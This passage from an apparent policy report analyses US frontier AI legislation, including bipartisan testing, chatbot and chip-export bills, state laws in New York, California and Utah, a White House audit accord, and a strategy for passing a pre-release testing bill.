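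CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which depends on Wagener's assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI. No independent estimate supports the total. He also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025. States enacted only 131 of them, about 12%, and many of those did not concern frontier models.

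The complaint about state rules is strongest where they contradict each other, but the main frontier AI laws have been mostly compatible so far. A developer that reports every serious incident within New York's 72 hours will usually also meet California's 15-day deadline. But if 20 states each required their own form, auditor and definition of an incident, compliance could cost a lot without making anyone safer. A single federal report that every state accepts would solve much of this problem, and states could still punish a company that fails to file it.

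### Bills with sponsors in both parties

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have written two of the clearest examples of bipartisan AI safety legislation. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a federal testing program before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those that don't comply. Their GUARD Act would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors, require chatbot companies to verify ages, and make chatbots tell users that they aren't human. A national security official could support the first bill and a parent the second, though either might not support both.

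| Bill | Sponsors or leading supporters | What it would do | Who would enforce it | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Require testing before release | Department of Energy | Introduced September 2025 |
| GUARD Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Keep AI companions away from minors | Attorney general | Introduced October 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Require audits, incident reports and safety assessments | Secretary of Commerce | 11 co-sponsors by November 2026; Trahan is rewriting it |
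| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley (R), Murphy (D) | Let hacking victims sue the developers and operators of AI agents | Courts | Proposed |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Banks (R), Warren (D) | Restrict exports of advanced AI chips | Department of Commerce | Leaders have agreed to add it to the defense bill |

Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January expires, and sponsors who reintroduce it can change the parts that lost them support. The current FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend work on a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring. Trahan's rewrite would also require audits and disclosures when a company uses AI systems to help build new ones with little human involvement. Each of these provisions may please safety advocates but make it harder for Obernolte to support the bill.

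The chip bill has advanced furthest, though it covers hardware sales to China and wouldn't require anyone to test a model. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 to 2 in January 2026, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. In early December, Tim Scott, the Republican who led the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to put the bill and two related ones in the defense package, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Eastland describes the bill as banning exports of the best chips for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban.

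Supporters had three advantages that audit bills lack. Many Republicans already wanted to restrict China's access to technology. A scandal involving the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia and a suspected Chinese intelligence agent made the company harder to defend. And Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so supporters could add their measure to that bill instead of seeking a separate vote in each chamber.

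### State laws and the White House accord

Democrats hold large majorities in the California and Illinois legislatures, so they had enough votes to pass California's frontier AI law (SB 53) and Illinois's SB 315 without any Republicans. The laws' passage therefore doesn't show that the parties agree. To find out whether they do, an advocate would need to look up how many Republicans voted for each law.

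New York offers better evidence. In June 2025 its Senate passed the RAISE Act 58 to 1, and its Assembly passed it 119 to 22. Democrats held 41 seats in the Senate and 103 in the Assembly, so at least 17 Republican senators and 16 Republican Assembly members must have voted for it. The bill these Republicans supported was stricter than the law that takes effect in January, because Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it.

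Republican-led states have agreed most easily on narrower laws. Tennessee's legislature passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 by 93 to 0 in the House and 30 to 0 in the Senate. Country music is a major industry there, and the law protects local artists from a specific harm. According to Keith, Fiefia's bill in Utah includes incident reports, public safety protocols and whistleblower protection. This is closer to New York's law than to Tennessee's. Fiefia withdrew the bill in 2026 and plans to reintroduce it in the next session. A recorded vote by Utah's Republican majority would reveal more about Republican support for frontier rules than another vote in California.

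California's SB 813 may also interest conservatives. The version Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, introduced in 2025 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defense in some lawsuits. This could provide audits without creating a large agency, which Fiefia and his colleagues are also trying to do in Utah. But a developer could choose the most lenient certifier, and an injured person could lose a lawsuit because that certifier missed a problem.

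The six companies in the White House accord of September 2026 have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December, at least a year before Illinois requires yearly audits. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that misses the deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure, rather than the court penalty it could face for breaking a state law. The next president could also abandon the accord without asking Congress.

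Supporters and opponents of mandatory audits can both cite the accord. If all six companies have auditors by January, they will find it harder to argue that audits are impossible, and a law would add less to their costs. Opponents can reply that the companies have already solved the problem. Legislators could settle part of that dispute by asking each company what its auditor was allowed to examine and whether the auditor's report will be public.

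### Organized groups that legislators listen to

Legislators hear more from organized groups than from the average poll respondent. Parents were especially effective against the moratorium. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who says a chatbot pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself, wrote that the moratorium would let companies market dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability". Her story gave senators from both parties a reason to protect state laws. An advocate who wants such parents to support a frontier bill should first ask what they want from it, because a test for bioweapons risk wouldn't have protected Garcia's son.

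Religious and family groups also opposed the ban, including the Minnesota Family Council and the Center for Arizona Policy, two conservative Christian organizations. So did the NAACP and the American Federation of Teachers, a union that usually supports Democrats. Much of their shared concern was about sexual exploitation and children's mental health. This doesn't show that churches or their members would ask for audits of frontier models, but a local pastor who already works on child safety is a better first contact than a list of churchgoers.

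Unions have a more direct interest in a whistleblower law, since it protects employees from being fired for reporting danger. Their members' worry about layoffs calls for different policies, such as the retraining fund proposed by Senator Mark Warner. A campaign could offer to support both without suggesting that one can replace the other.

National security conservatives have already accepted limits on AI companies when the aim is to keep technology from China. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote the AI OVERWATCH Act, and Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, backed its limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. This group may be open to tests of whether a model can help hackers attack a power grid, or to rules requiring developers to protect their models from theft, but it may also be quick to oppose anything that appears to slow American companies.

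Local officials are a neglected audience. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports surveys of random samples of elected county, city and township officials. From 2022 to 2023, agreement that the government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republican officials and from 75% to 84% among Democratic ones. The gap between the parties probably did narrow, since it fell from 32 points to 16 and the margin of error on that change is about 11 points. However, the surveys reached different people each year and asked only whether they agreed or disagreed with a statement.

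About half of these officials said they weren't informed enough to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought they were unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. The second figure has probably fallen since then because of data centers. An advocate could offer a county commissioner a short, neutral briefing on AI, then ask whether the commissioner would sign a letter to a senator. A letter from 30 Republican commissioners may influence a Republican senator more than a national poll would, because the senator probably knows some of them and may need their help in a primary.

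### What holds bills back

Lobbying seems to work best when legislators don't have to vote in public. In 2025 Nvidia and the White House got an earlier chip bill by Banks removed from the defense package while leaders negotiated the final text. Banks says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill. Large technology companies also lobbied for the moratorium that summer, but they lost in a recorded vote. Advocates with public opinion on their side should therefore ask for a hearing and a roll call, and watch closely when negotiators meet in private.

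AI is a low priority for most voters, so legislators can easily delay. A senator who supports audits can let a bill wait for a year without hearing many complaints. Industry groups also have less reason to compromise when they expect a bill to stall. They usually insist on preemption of state laws as part of any deal. Many Democrats will accept preemption only in exchange for strong federal rules, and some Republicans won't accept it at all.

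Supporters of strict rules disagree about who should enforce them. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Department of Energy, which has experience with nuclear weapons. Obernolte and Trahan chose the secretary of commerce. Other bills rely on the secretary of homeland security or a new agency. The choice affects which congressional committee controls the bill, how much money the regulator needs, and how much Republicans will trust it. Alan Butler of EPIC doubts that existing agencies have enough expertise and coordination.

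Members of Congress disagree about whether to create a new committee for AI. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a special Senate committee to coordinate AI work, while Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland preferred a joint committee of both chambers. Some Democrats who expect to lead existing committees object that another panel would complicate their work. In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out a special AI panel as of October, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one. A campaign that plans around one committee could find in February that another has taken over AI.

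### A plan for a testing bill

Suppose an advocacy group decides to pursue mandatory safety tests before release, starting from the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, the proposal had at least 72% support in each party, the highest such minimum among the eight proposals compared earlier. The poll question didn't mention that testing might help China, so the group should first measure whether that objection lowers support. To detect a fall in Republican support from 72% to 65%, it would need to survey about 690 Republicans who are shown the objection and another 690 who aren't, assigned at random.

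Hawley would supply one of the four Republican votes needed to end debate if all 56 Democrats vote yes. The group could also approach Banks and McCormick, who have worked on chip exports, and Chuck Grassley of Iowa, who sponsored the whistleblower bill with Democrat Chris Coons. That work doesn't commit them to supporting safety tests, so the group should expect to need other sponsors too. In the House, it could begin with Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who co-chairs the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with two Democrats. His support could help persuade some of the 31 House Republicans needed to override a veto.

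The Senate Commerce Committee is the natural place to start, and Cantwell is in line to lead it. She calls for incident reports in her framework, so the group could suggest using them to decide which dangers the tests should cover. A hearing in the spring of 2027 would leave time to attach the bill to that year's defense package if it can't get a vote on its own. Tests for cyberattacks and weapons fit a defense bill better than rules on hiring or chatbots do. The group would still need the approval of every committee with authority over the subject, as the sponsors of the chip bills did.

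Companies will probably argue that slow government testers could delay an American model for months while Chinese developers release theirs. That is a real risk if Congress creates the tests without paying for enough experts. The bill could give testers 60 days, after which a company may release its model unless the testers have found a danger listed in the law. Testers in a hurry may miss something, so the bill should let them extend the deadline once if they publish a reason.

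As a concession, the group could offer narrow preemption. While the federal program exists, no state could require a second pre-release test of the same model for the same dangers. States would give up little for now, since their frontier laws deal mainly with transparency, audits and incident reports, which they could keep. Companies would face one test instead of a possible 50. Congress should have to renew the arrangement after a few years, which would partly answer Fiefia's complaint that AI changes too quickly for long bans. The group should not trade away state laws on children, fraud or incident reporting, because it would lose the support of many of the people who defeated the moratorium.

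Trump's signature would reduce the number of Republican votes needed to enact the bill more than any change to its text. He has already ordered a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine frontier models, and Republican sponsors could tell him that the bill would make his policy permanent. They should probably make that case in private, because Democratic voters may support testing less if they associate it with his administration.

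The group should also decide in advance when to stop. If the China objection pushes Republican support below half, or if Hawley is still the only Republican sponsor by the summer, the group could move its money to the Grassley and Coons whistleblower bill. Support for that bill never fell below 68%, and the bill doesn't require a new testing agency.
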